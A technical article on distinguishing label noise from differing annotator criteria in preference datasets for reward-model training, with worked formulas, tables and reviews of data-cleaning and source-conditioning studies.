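Gao and colleagues' own experiment avoids this problem by treating one large reward model as the gold standard. They corrupted its choices at rates of up to 50% and trained smaller language models on the resulting labels. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower it by 20 to 30. The three kinds of noise they tried did similar harm at the same rate. All three corrupt labels from a single gold standard, so the experiment gives no evidence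 about mixing two standards.

### Different standards

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation. Annotators who give their best judgement can still disagree because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, or more than one answer is right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such causes in two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if its annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000 diverged. They developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then independently coded another 50 from each. The table shows the most common causes they found, and a pair can have several.

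| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotation errors. But this kind of coding identifies possible causes of a disagreement, which may not include the actual cause. Findeis and colleagues found a difference in verbosity in at least 94% of pairs in the three datasets they compared, so a disagreement caused by a random click would often look like one about verbosity. Coding some pairs on which all annotators agreed would show how often each possible cause is present without a disagreement. The row for errors in a response is also partly label noise,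 since some annotators will have missed a factual mistake that they would have penalised had they noticed it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count both careless errors and different standards as hidden context, but they prove that the two can have different effects. If each response's score varies around its average because of independent noise with the same distribution for every response, Bradley-Terry training generally still ranks the responses by their average score. With hidden context in general, it ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative. They assume that annotators compare all responses equally often. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to other sampling rates by weighting each alternative by how often it appears.

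The difference becomes visible when the cleaning-products prompt has a third response, a rambling reply that never names a chemical. A's annotators put the direct answer first, the refusal second and the rambling reply last. B's annotators put the refusal first, the rambling reply second and the direct answer last. In the first scenario, three quarters of the labels come from A and the rest from B, with no errors. In the second, everyone agrees with A's ranking but gets each comparison wrong a quarter of the time. The direct answer beats the refusal in 75% of labels in both scenarios. The table gives the Borda counts when the direct answer and the refusal appear equally often.

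| Rambling replies as a share of responses | Two standards: direct answer | Two standards: refusal | Errors only: direct answer | Errors only: refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

When annotators use two standards, adding more rambling replies moves the refusal above the direct answer even though no annotator has changed their mind, whereas with errors alone the direct answer stays on top at any sampling rate. A developer who treats a mixture of standards as noise could therefore end up with a ranking that depends on which responses happened to be sampled. Shirali and colleagues stress that this problem remains even with unlimited data.

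Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. Hidden context accounts for the rest. For one version of the model, r² was 0.89 on HH-RLHF's helpful half, 0.77 on its harmless half and 0.53 on both together. Pooling the halves adds no new mistakes, so if mistakes were the only hidden context, r² for the pool should be near the values for the separate halves. The drop suggests that the halves follow different standards. A low r² on a single source would be harder to interpret, because noise lowers it too.

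### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that both explanations assume annotators had a preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

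The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. PRISM contains 683 pairs of near-identical items in which the same annotator scored both items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%), and in 44 of those the prompt and response were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes (the annotator had no real preference), 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement problems and one as a genuine preference that had not settled. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

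In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They gave inconsistent scores to 36% of similar prompts, but this figure includes prompts that did differ in harm. For prompts that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases and 16 to 30 points apart in another 12.5%.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Excluding the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that the inconsistency is biased toward leniency, which ordinary random noise would not explain. The scale's upper limit may account for part of this, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

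The paper argues that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who passed attention checks and vary with the content. It also argues against relying on a statistical model with separate error rates for each annotator and item. A single noise term would hide the difference between labels with no preference behind them, which the paper says should be excluded, and labels that depend on the wording, which still carry some information.

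Their results may overstate the problem for preference pairs. Repeating a score out of 100 is harder than choosing the same response twice, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The 44 identical cases are also a small sample and were chosen because the scores differed, so we can't infer from the 25 non-attitudes how common they are among all labels.

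Annotators may also hold stable preferences but understand the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each would give the same answers if asked again, so repeat labels from the same person would not reveal the problem. In B, some annotators might take "could help someone cause harm" to cover any mention of toxic gas, while others might exclude safety warnings. This is a difference in criteria within B, but the remedy is to clarify the instructions.

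### Estimating how much disagreement is noise

A developer can use repeated labels to estimate how much of the disagreement between two sources comes from ordinary error. Suppose that each source's criterion favours one response in every pair, and that annotators pick the other response with probability e₁ in one source and e₂ in the other. When the criteria agree on a pair, the labels differ only if exactly one annotator errs:

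n = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂

When the criteria are opposed, a single error makes the labels agree, so they differ with probability 1 − n. If the criteria are opposed on a share c of the matched pairs, the expected disagreement is

d = (1 − c)n + c(1 − n) = n + c(1 − 2n)

and therefore

c = (d − n) / (1 − 2n)

To get the error rates, the developer has a sample of pairs labelled twice within each source. Two labels from the same source differ with probability r = 2e(1 − e), so

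e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Repeated labels disagree 18% of the time within both A and B, which gives an error rate of 10% in each. Then n is 0.18, d is 0.24, and c = 0.06/0.64, or about 0.09. The criteria are therefore opposed on roughly 9% of matched pairs, and noise explains most of the 240 conflicts. Repeating the calculation by topic shows that the opposition is concentrated in questions like the one about cleaning products, where d is 0.80 and c is 0.97. For the other 900 pairs, c is almost zero.

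In C, repeated labels disagree 25.5% of the time, so the error rate is 15%. For A and C, n is 0.22, d is 0.58, and c = 0.36/0.56, or about 0.64. This value is high because 62.5% of the matches are the false ones in which only C's user states a plan to hurt someone. The formula correctly detects that the right answers are opposed, but it can't distinguish a difference in prompts from a severe difference in criteria. On the 375 genuine matches, d is 0.18 and c is −0.07. A share can't be negative, but sampling error can produce a negative estimate when the true value is zero.

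The estimate of c is sensitive to the error rates. If the error rates of A and B were both 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 0.09 to 0.05, and at 13.9% it would be zero. If the developer estimates each error rate from 500 repeated pairs, the 95% interval for c runs from about 0.04 to 0.14.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, but annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs. Suppose they guess on a fifth of the pairs, the same fifth in both sources, and make no errors elsewhere. An expert audit would find an error rate of 10%, which gives n = 0.18 and c = 0.09. But noise would cause disagreement on only 10% of pairs, so the true c would be 0.175. Estimating n from repeated labels avoids this mistake because those labels would also disagree 10% of the time.

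Repeated labels do not help distinguish label noise from a difference in criteria if each source has its own hard pairs. If A's annotators guess on one fifth of the pairs and B's on a different fifth, repeated labels disagree 10% of the time within each source, but labels from different sources disagree 20% of the time. The formula then gives c = 0.125, although the criteria are never opposed.

Errors that a source's annotators share are even harder to detect. If a misleading example in B's training materials causes B's annotators all to make the same mistake, their repeated labels will agree, and the formula will treat the mistake as part of B's criterion. Repeated labels also would not reveal whether a script had swapped B's preferred and rejected responses.

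### The noise ceiling

If errors are equally likely on every pair, a source with error rate e has a noise ceiling of 1 − e, which is 90% for A and B and 85% for C.

The ceiling is lower if the same disagreement is concentrated on fewer pairs. Repeated labels in A would also disagree 18% of the time if annotators guessed on 36% of pairs and never erred on the rest. No model could then exceed 50% accuracy on the guessed pairs, so the ceiling would be 82%. An 18% disagreement rate therefore puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%. A's own model reaches 72%, so at least ten points of its shortfall come from something other than label noise, such as too little training data.

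The same reasoning gives a ceiling for transfer from A to B. A perfect model of A's criterion would match B's labels on 90% of the matched pairs where the criteria agree and 10% of those where they are opposed. Its overall accuracy would be 0.906 × 90% + 0.094 × 10% = 82.5%, compared with 90% for a perfect model of B's criterion.

Many datasets lack the repeated labels needed for these estimates. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries. At least one of the five differed from the others on 49% of comparisons, but without repeated labels, the researchers could not measure each person's consistency. Dong and colleagues argue that this consistency limits how much annotator identity can improve a model's predictions. Likewise, adding the source of each pair to a reward model's input cannot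 raise its accuracy above the noise ceiling.

### Predicting the direction of a conflict

A developer can also train a small classifier on some of the conflicting pairs to predict from the text which response each source prefers, then test it on other conflicting pairs with different prompts. If A and B share a criterion and make independent errors at the same rate, each is right in half of the conflicts, so no classifier can beat 50% accuracy except by luck.

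The baseline is higher when one source is more reliable. If two sources share a criterion but have error rates of 10% and 15%, the more reliable one is right in 0.9 × 0.15 / 0.22 = 61% of conflicts. A classifier that identifies the correct label can therefore predict the direction of 61% of them, even though all the conflicts are noise.

Suppose A's annotators chose the direct answer in 79 of the 80 conflicts with B on questions like the one about cleaning products, and the other 160 conflicts have no pattern. A classifier that learns this gets 79 right, plus about half of the 160, for an accuracy of 66%. Chance would be 50%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is clear evidence that some of the conflict is systematic.

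Biases are systematic too, so a classifier that can predict the direction of conflicts between two sources isn't clear evidence that their criteria differ. For example, if one source's annotators skim and pick the longer response when they run out of time, length will predict the direction of many conflicts, but those labels are still mistakes under that source's own instructions. To see what the classifier is using, the developer can look at which response features the sources reward in opposite directions, then compare those features with the written instructions. A pattern that the instructions call for is probably a criterion, but one that they never mention could be either a bias or an unwritten standard.

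Asking annotators to review their labels can help separate label noise from a difference in criteria. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Later, they checked whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably found an error. But of the 153 rejected explanations for "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only by other annotators, so self-review would have missed most of these suspected errors.

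Conflicts may reflect different criteria even if a classifier fails to beat the baseline, because there may be too few conflicts to learn from or the annotators may have relied on information missing from the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested an easier task, predicting which pairs will divide annotators. Ordinary reward models had an AUC of 0.40 to 0.49, no better than chance, while models trained to predict a distribution of opinions reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Much of the disagreement was therefore hard to predict, even though Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider most of it genuine.

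### Why single labels are not enough

With one label per source on each matched pair, the developer can calculate how often the sources disagree but not each source's error rate. The 24% disagreement rate observed between A and B is consistent with every row of this table.

| Error rate in each source | Share of pairs with opposed criteria |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 24% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 13.9% | 0% |

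More matched pairs would make the 24% estimate more precise but would not favour one row over another. Knowing each label's source does not help either, because every row already uses that information.

Repeated labels narrow the range, but it matters who gives them. Suppose two annotators at A disagree 18% of the time on questions like the one about cleaning products. This could happen because everyone makes random mistakes 10% of the time, or because nine annotators in ten always choose the direct answer and the tenth always chooses the refusal. If the same people label the pairs again, they will contradict themselves 18% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

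Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a formula for τ, their measure of lasting disagreement between people:

τ = 2 × (disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves)

It gives 0 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. To find α, the share of labels with no strict preference behind them, the developer also has to let annotators abstain. Separating all three explanations requires both repeats and abstentions, because the developer can't find α from repeats or τ from abstentions.

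Measuring these quantities for a single comparison is impractical. Suppose τ and α are each at least 0.1 from the threshold at which the developer would act differently. Saravanan and colleagues' bounds then require about 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 61,000 single labels to guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence. The bounds are conservative, but a developer will still have to average over a topic or type of response.

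Annotator identities can help even without exact repeats. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into item difficulty, differences between annotators and interactions between them. In its case study, some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed, which random mistakes would not produce.

Assumptions about how preferences in different comparisons relate can sometimes replace this information. In the example with the rambling reply, the direct answer gets 75% of labels against the refusal in both scenarios. But the refusal beats the rambling reply every time if there are two standards, and only 75% of the time if everyone shares A's ranking and errs at the same rate. A statistical model covering all three comparisons could use that difference to distinguish the scenarios.

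The approach has limits even when annotators compare many responses. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) cites a proof that mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable in general, meaning that different mixtures can produce the same data. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies a weaker standard for two types of user, which allows recovery to fail in a negligible share of possible cases. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they contain few of the overlapping comparisons that such models need.

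### Whose criterion to adopt

A developer could estimate c precisely and still not know whether to prefer the direct answer or the refusal, but training on the pool makes that choice anyway. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. For A and B, the rule favours whichever source supplied more labels.

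Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of different types of user, and say that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification. They also prove that anonymous labels are not enough to learn this average. The argument for equal weights is less convincing for sources like A and B, whose annotators follow instructions that someone else wrote, because we can learn little about whether a rule is right from the number of people hired to apply it.

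Another option is to be cautious wherever the standards conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted a range of scores for each response, then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that range. On prompts designed to make a model misbehave, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The cautious method gave more weight to the possibility of a bad outcome, which is a choice about values rather than a discovery that harmlessness is the correct criterion.

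The same kind of choice can arise earlier, when someone decides what counts as an error. If an expert who shares A's views audits B's labels, the expert will mistake differences in criteria for errors, and B's estimated error rate will rise. Reviewers should therefore judge every label by its own source's written criterion. The final product can still use either source's criterion. A chatbot for children might follow B's rule on dangerous chemicals, while one for cleaning companies might follow A's.

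## Testing the diagnosis by changing the flagged data

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can change them, retrain the reward model and see whether it improves. Each remedy therefore tests the assumption behind it. A developer who drops, flips or relabels a pair assumes that its label is an error. One who gives the reward model each pair's source as an input assumes that both sources' labels are right by their own criteria. Giving some pairs more weight requires only that the developer has chosen a target, such as performance on science questions.

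### Designing the experiment

Suppose A and B have 20,000 training pairs each. B's pairs include 2,000 on questions like the one about cleaning products, and the refusal is the preferred response in 1,800 of them. The developer suspects these 1,800 labels are mistakes and trains the pooled model on each of four versions of the data. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, on the same test sets for all four versions.

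| Change to the training data | A | B, dangerous mixtures | B, other topics | B overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Flip the 1,800 suspected labels | 72 | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| Flip 1,800 random labels from B | 70 | 50 | 69 | 67 |
| Add the source's name to the input | 72 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Flipping the suspected labels raises accuracy on A by two points but lowers it on B by two, leaving the average over both sources at 69%. A developer who checked only A would mistake this for an improvement. Adding the source's name raises accuracy on both, as one would expect if the refusals follow a different criterion.

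Accuracy on B's recorded labels can't show whether the refusals are errors, because a systematic error such as swapped columns would affect the test labels too. The developer needs a small test set relabelled by people who follow B's written instructions and don't see the old labels. Flipping the flagged labels in the training data should raise accuracy on that set if the refusals are errors, and lower it if B's instructions call for them.

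The random set shows how much of an effect comes from changing any 1,800 labels. For deletion, it also controls for the smaller training set, as long as every version trains for the same number of steps. Doing better than random flips is weak evidence, because random flips mostly turn correct labels into wrong ones, so flipping the suspected labels should also do better than leaving them alone or deleting them. Where possible, the random pairs should match the suspected ones in topic and length, so that deleting them changes the mix of prompts in the same way.

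The number of seeds limits how strong the evidence can be. If every run of one version beats every run of the other, an exact permutation test with m seeds per version gives

smallest two-sided p-value = 2 / C(2m, m)

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m runs out of 2m. The result is 0.10 for three seeds, 0.029 for four and 0.008 for five, so three seeds can never reach the 5% level on this test.

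### Flipping LMArena's labels on refusals

Movva and colleagues tested whether LMArena's votes against refusals were making reward models unsafe. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they flipped up to 1,000 labels so that the refusal was marked as preferred, then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the relabeled data. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test set where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

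This is good evidence that those votes taught the model to favour unsafe answers. The original accuracy was far below chance, safety improved as the number of flips grew, and nothing else changed measurably. A comparison with randomly chosen flips would have made the case stronger, though 1,000 random flips seem unlikely to have had such a large effect.

The experiment does not show that LMArena's voters made mistakes. RewardBench 2 counts the safe response as correct, so a model trained to favour refusals of harmful requests should do better on it whatever the voters wanted. The model trained on the flipped labels should do worse on held-out LMArena votes of the same kind. A developer can reasonably decide to overrule the voters, but would then be choosing a different criterion rather than correcting mistakes.

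Movva and colleagues also applied the flips to LMArena's ratings of language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's Elo scale, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50. Changing the criterion for one kind of request can therefore change a leaderboard considerably.

### Repairing flagged records in HH-RLHF

After Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the records their method flagged, Song and colleagues retrained on four versions of HH-RLHF using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model gives each response an implicit reward based on how much more likely the response has become since training began, so its accuracy can be measured on test pairs.

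One version of the data was unchanged, and another left out the confirmed errors. A third flipped 2,890 labels and deleted the 974 pairs in which both responses were faulty. The fourth was made without Gemini's verdicts and left out 8,344 flagged pairs, including 4,969 that Gemini had cleared. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Pairs | Unchanged | Errors deleted | Errors flipped | All flagged pairs deleted |
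| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 8,535 | 68.45 | 68.76 | 68.96 | 68.79 |
| Repaired labels | 8,486 | 69.18 | 69.57 | 69.77 | 69.71 |
| Flipped labels only | 142 | 69.01 | 71.83 | 70.42 | 72.54 |
| Flipped labels that at least two arbitrators called errors | 97 | 76.29 | 75.26 | 77.32 | 79.38 |

The best version gains 0.5 to 0.6 points on the full test sets and 3.1 to 3.5 points on the flipped labels. The larger gains amount to only five of 142 pairs (3.5 points) and three of 97 (3.1 points). The 0.5-point gain on the original labels is about 44 pairs. If one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the test set, the standard error is 0.34 points, so this gain could be chance.

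Song and colleagues also restarted training from a shared checkpoint at step 1,000 of 1,254, with five seeds per version. Every run with flipped errors beat every unchanged run on the flipped test labels, by 3.6 points on average (p = 0.008, the lowest possible value with five seeds per version). This is stronger evidence of a real effect, although runs that share a starting point vary less than fully independent ones.

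None of the four versions changes a random set of pairs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of removing errors from that of removing unusual records. The last column suggests that this matters, because that version did about as well as deleting only the confirmed errors, even though Gemini had cleared more than half of the deleted pairs.

During training, accuracy on the confirmed errors stayed at 41%, compared with 71% on clean records. Early in training, later updates also worked against 56.7% of the confirmed errors and 37.0% of the clean records. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are genuine contradictions. Careful labels from a minority source would show the same pattern, as B's do in the cleaning-products pool.

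### Comparing cleaning methods

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Their results show that a gain can easily come from something other than removing wrong labels. One method kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without using the labels. It raised the average score of the language model's responses from 6.00 to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but made little difference on HelpSteer2 and slightly lowered the score on UltraFeedback.

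They also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that a committee of reward models had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, so flipping the label doesn't help.

The ranking of the methods depended on which model judged the results. Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected gave the highest average score on all four datasets when another reward model did the scoring, but it came first only on HelpSteer2 when GPT-4o was the judge. The differences in GPT-4o's verdicts are often small for a sample of 200 prompts, so the two rankings may conflict less than they seem to. Yeh and Li point out that no ground truth exists for preference labels, so their benchmark can't measure how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

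Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can also exaggerate a gain. For methods that remove a fixed share of the data, Yeh and Li report the best result from four shares. Deleting the 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest reward gaps gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, compared with 6.00 without cleaning. The scores show no clear trend, so the best one may be partly due to luck. Developers should use validation data to choose the share.

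### Different treatment for different causes

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cleaning method that treats different causes of unreliable labels differently. The "source" in its name, source-aware cleaning, refers to these causes, not to datasets. Eight public reward models voted on every label in HH-RLHF. Three annotators then reviewed 160 pairs and could rate both responses good or both bad.

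The resulting method flips the label if all eight reward models disagree with it, which happens in 7% of pairs. In the harmless half, it deletes pairs where only one to three of the models agree with the label, about 31% of that half, because both responses in these pairs are often bad. It keeps all other pairs to preserve differences in taste and criteria. With GPT-4o as judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data.

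The flipping rule corrects mistakes, but it also reverses labels that reflect different criteria, which the method is supposed to preserve. Yeh and colleagues looked at the unanimously rejected pairs on which their own annotators also sided against the label, all of which the rule flips. They classed 64% of these as plain mistakes. Another 18% involved subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and in the remaining 18% both responses were harmful, wrong or irrelevant.

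The method's treatment of bad pairs is easier to reuse. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators mark both responses as bad, which would save developers from guessing later which labels were forced choices.

### Telling the reward model where a pair came from

If two sources use different criteria, a reward model given the source's name should predict both sets of labels better. By the earlier estimates, A's and B's criteria are opposed on about 9.4% of their matched pairs, and annotators err 10% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from each source, a model without the source's name can correctly predict at most 50% of the labels on the opposed pairs on average, while a model with the name can predict up to 90%. The gain across all matched pairs is therefore at most roughly 0.094 × 40, or about 4 percentage points.

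The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a test of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The developers trained the model on up to 2.4 million pooled preference pairs, using a different system prompt (a short instruction before the conversation) for each kind of data. They compared the result with the same model trained on mixed data without these prompts. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

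| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, helpful (base) | 73.3 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful (online) | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.7 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 72.1 | 77.2 | 5.1 |

The smallest gain is on the harmless half of HH-RLHF, although that half conflicts most with general-purpose data in the cross-source tests. Its hostile prompts probably make that half easy to recognise without a label, as with C. Summaries and Reddit replies gain much more, perhaps because a style preferred in those sources is rejected in others and the text gives fewer clues about which standard applies.

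A gain alone does not prove that the criteria differ, because a source's name might only help the model adjust to a different format. A stricter check is to give the trained model the wrong name at test time. If A and B differ only in noise, accuracy on B's pairs should hardly change when they are given A's name. If their criteria differ, accuracy on B's questions about dangerous mixtures should fall well below 50%, while accuracy on B's other topics should barely change. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* compares only models with and without the prompts, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

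The same approach works for individual annotators. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate coefficient for each of Community Alignment's most active annotators, measuring their preference for paragraphs over lists, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised AUC on the person's other conversations by up to 1.1 points. The gain is small, but it is evidence of stable differences in taste, because random errors would not carry over to new conversations.

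Conditioning the reward model on the source also means the developer has to choose which source's name to give the model when it scores a new response.

### Learning weights from a target set

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, let a small set of trusted pairs decide how much each training pair should count. The reward model minimises a weighted loss

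L_w(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

where zᵢ is a training pair, ℓ is the Bradley-Terry loss, θ stands for the model's parameters and no weight wᵢ can be negative. All weights start at 1. After training, Driss and colleagues measure the loss on the target set and compute how it would have changed if each weight had been slightly different. This derivative is called a metagradient, because it runs back through the training process itself. They then raise the weights that would have lowered the target loss, reduce the others, and train again.

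With only one training step, increasing a pair's weight helps if its gradient points the same way as the target set's gradient. On the cleaning-products pair, where pooled training gives a gap of log 3, the gradient with respect to that gap is −0.25 for one of A's labels and 0.75 for one of B's. The change in a label's weight is proportional to the product of its gradient and the target's.

| Target label | Change for A's labels | Change for B's labels |
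| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | +0.06 | −0.19 |
| Refusal | −0.19 | +0.56 |

When the target comes from one source, the method reduces the weight of the other source's labels, so a low weight does not mean that a label is wrong. It may not even mean that the label conflicts with the target, since pairs about poetry could lose weight because they don't help with physics. A developer can learn more by running the method twice, using a trusted set from a different source as the target each time. A label that loses weight both times may be wrong or of little use to either source, but one that gains weight with one target and loses it with the other points to a conflict between the targets.

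Driss and colleagues found that differentiating through only one step of training works much less well than differentiating through long stretches. They split training into 1, 10 or 20 segments and updated the pairs' weights after each. To save more compute, they learned the weights with a model of half a billion parameters and reused them for models of up to 7 billion, which still did better than models trained without weights. They also trained a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of its prompt and responses, so new pairs can be weighted without another round of optimisation.

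The main test used 155,577 LMArena pairs for training and 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs as the target. Weighting cut the loss on a separate set of such pairs by 15%, to 0.578. The best competing method, which kept only the training pairs with the highest estimated influence on the target, reached 0.619. In another run, weighting cut the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. The unweighted loss is close to 0.69, the loss of a model that scores all responses alike, so the unweighted model had learned little that was useful for these subjects.

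Some of this advantage could come simply from having the target pairs, which the unweighted model never saw. Driss and colleagues checked this by giving every method the same number of target-domain pairs. The best method kept 250 of them as the target and added the rest to the training data. It beat training on all of them at every budget.

They also mixed 45,000 human labels with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Without weights, the mixture did better than Gemini's labels alone but no better than the human labels alone. With weights, it did better than either, so Gemini's labels became useful once some of them could be discounted. Weighting also undid most of the damage from adding up to 10,000 pairs that LMArena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

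These results don't show whether Gemini's unhelpful labels were mistakes or followed another criterion, because the method treats both alike. The paper's theory doesn't distinguish them either. It defines the target's labelling rule as correct, so any source that disagrees with it is wrong by definition.

### When the evaluation shares the filter's criterion

A test of a remedy is circular if it uses the same criterion to flag labels and to evaluate the result. Suppose a developer cleans B by deleting every pair where A's reward model disagrees with B's label. At the accuracies given earlier, this filter removes 34% of B overall and 70% of the pairs about dangerous mixtures. In most of the deleted pairs on that topic, B's annotators chose a refusal, as their instructions require. If the developer then filters B's test set the same way, the accuracy of A's model on B rises from 66% to 100%,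 although neither the model nor B's annotators have improved.

Yeh and colleagues' results have a milder version of this problem. A model trained on the original HH-RLHF was 72% accurate on the original test set, and one trained on the cleaned data was 83% accurate on the cleaned test set. Part of the gain must come from the cleaned test set, which no longer contains many of the labels that are hard for reward models to predict. A fair comparison would test both models on both sets. Song and colleagues did this and found a gain of about half a point.

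An outside reward model can seem to confirm the diagnosis. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five public datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, FsfairX scored the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They describe the remaining pairs as potentially misaligned and report similar results with a second reward model.

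Like the 20–40% noise estimate, these figures measure disagreement, not label errors. If a share e of the labels are wrong and the reward model is wrong independently on a share f of pairs, then

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ef

A 75% agreement rate between the labels and a reward model is consistent with perfect labels and a reward model that is wrong a quarter of the time. It is also consistent with error rates of 10% in the labels and 19% in the reward model, or with no errors in either but different criteria. A second reward model adds little evidence if it was trained on similar data.

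FsfairX may not be fully independent of the datasets either. Its developers also assembled the Preference-700K pool, which includes UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, according to *OpenGenAlign* (2025). If FsfairX was trained on that pool, it agrees with those two datasets partly because it learned from their labels.

Djuhera and colleagues used the audit to build a new pool, UltraMix, from pairs with good prompts, high rewards and labels that matched FsfairX's scores. On average over 14 benchmarks, the first version beat TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, but it did worse on coding and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of this version, compared with 38% or 49% of TuluDPO (the paper gives both figures). Adding 20,000 pairs fixed both weaknesses, and the final pool is still 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

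Benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, guard against circularity because FsfairX does not score the answers. They show that UltraMix is a useful training set for those tasks, but they provide little evidence about labels on tone, refusals or controversial topics, where criteria are most likely to differ. The labels on the 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs that Djuhera and colleagues added also had to agree with FsfairX's scores, so restoring those pairs did not test whether the rejected labels were wrong.

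Developers can avoid most of this circularity by keeping three roles separate: the model that flags pairs, the people who decide whether the flagged labels are wrong, and the test that measures the result. Including at least one test for each source's criterion also helps. If removing B's refusals raises accuracy on a test that rewards direct answers and lowers it on one that rewards caution, the developer has changed the criterion rather than cleaned the data.

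### From diagnosis to action

A and C can stay in one pool, because a single model fits both without loss. A and B can share a pool for most topics, where their conflicts are mainly noise. For questions about dangerous mixtures, the developer has to add the source's name, train separate models, or choose one set of instructions and relabel. The table covers these and other cases.

| What the tests show | Most likely cause | Action |
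| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer is low, but the pooled model does as well as separate ones, and genuine matched pairs disagree no more than repeated labels within a source | Input shift | Pool |
| Nearly all exact matches have opposite labels | Swapped columns in one source | Correct the file and repeat the tests |
| Conflicts occur on all topics, about as often as repeated labels disagree | Label noise | Pool, and relabel the flagged pairs if the budget allows |
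| Flipping the flagged labels raises accuracy on new labels made under that source's own instructions | Systematic error | Relabel the affected topic |
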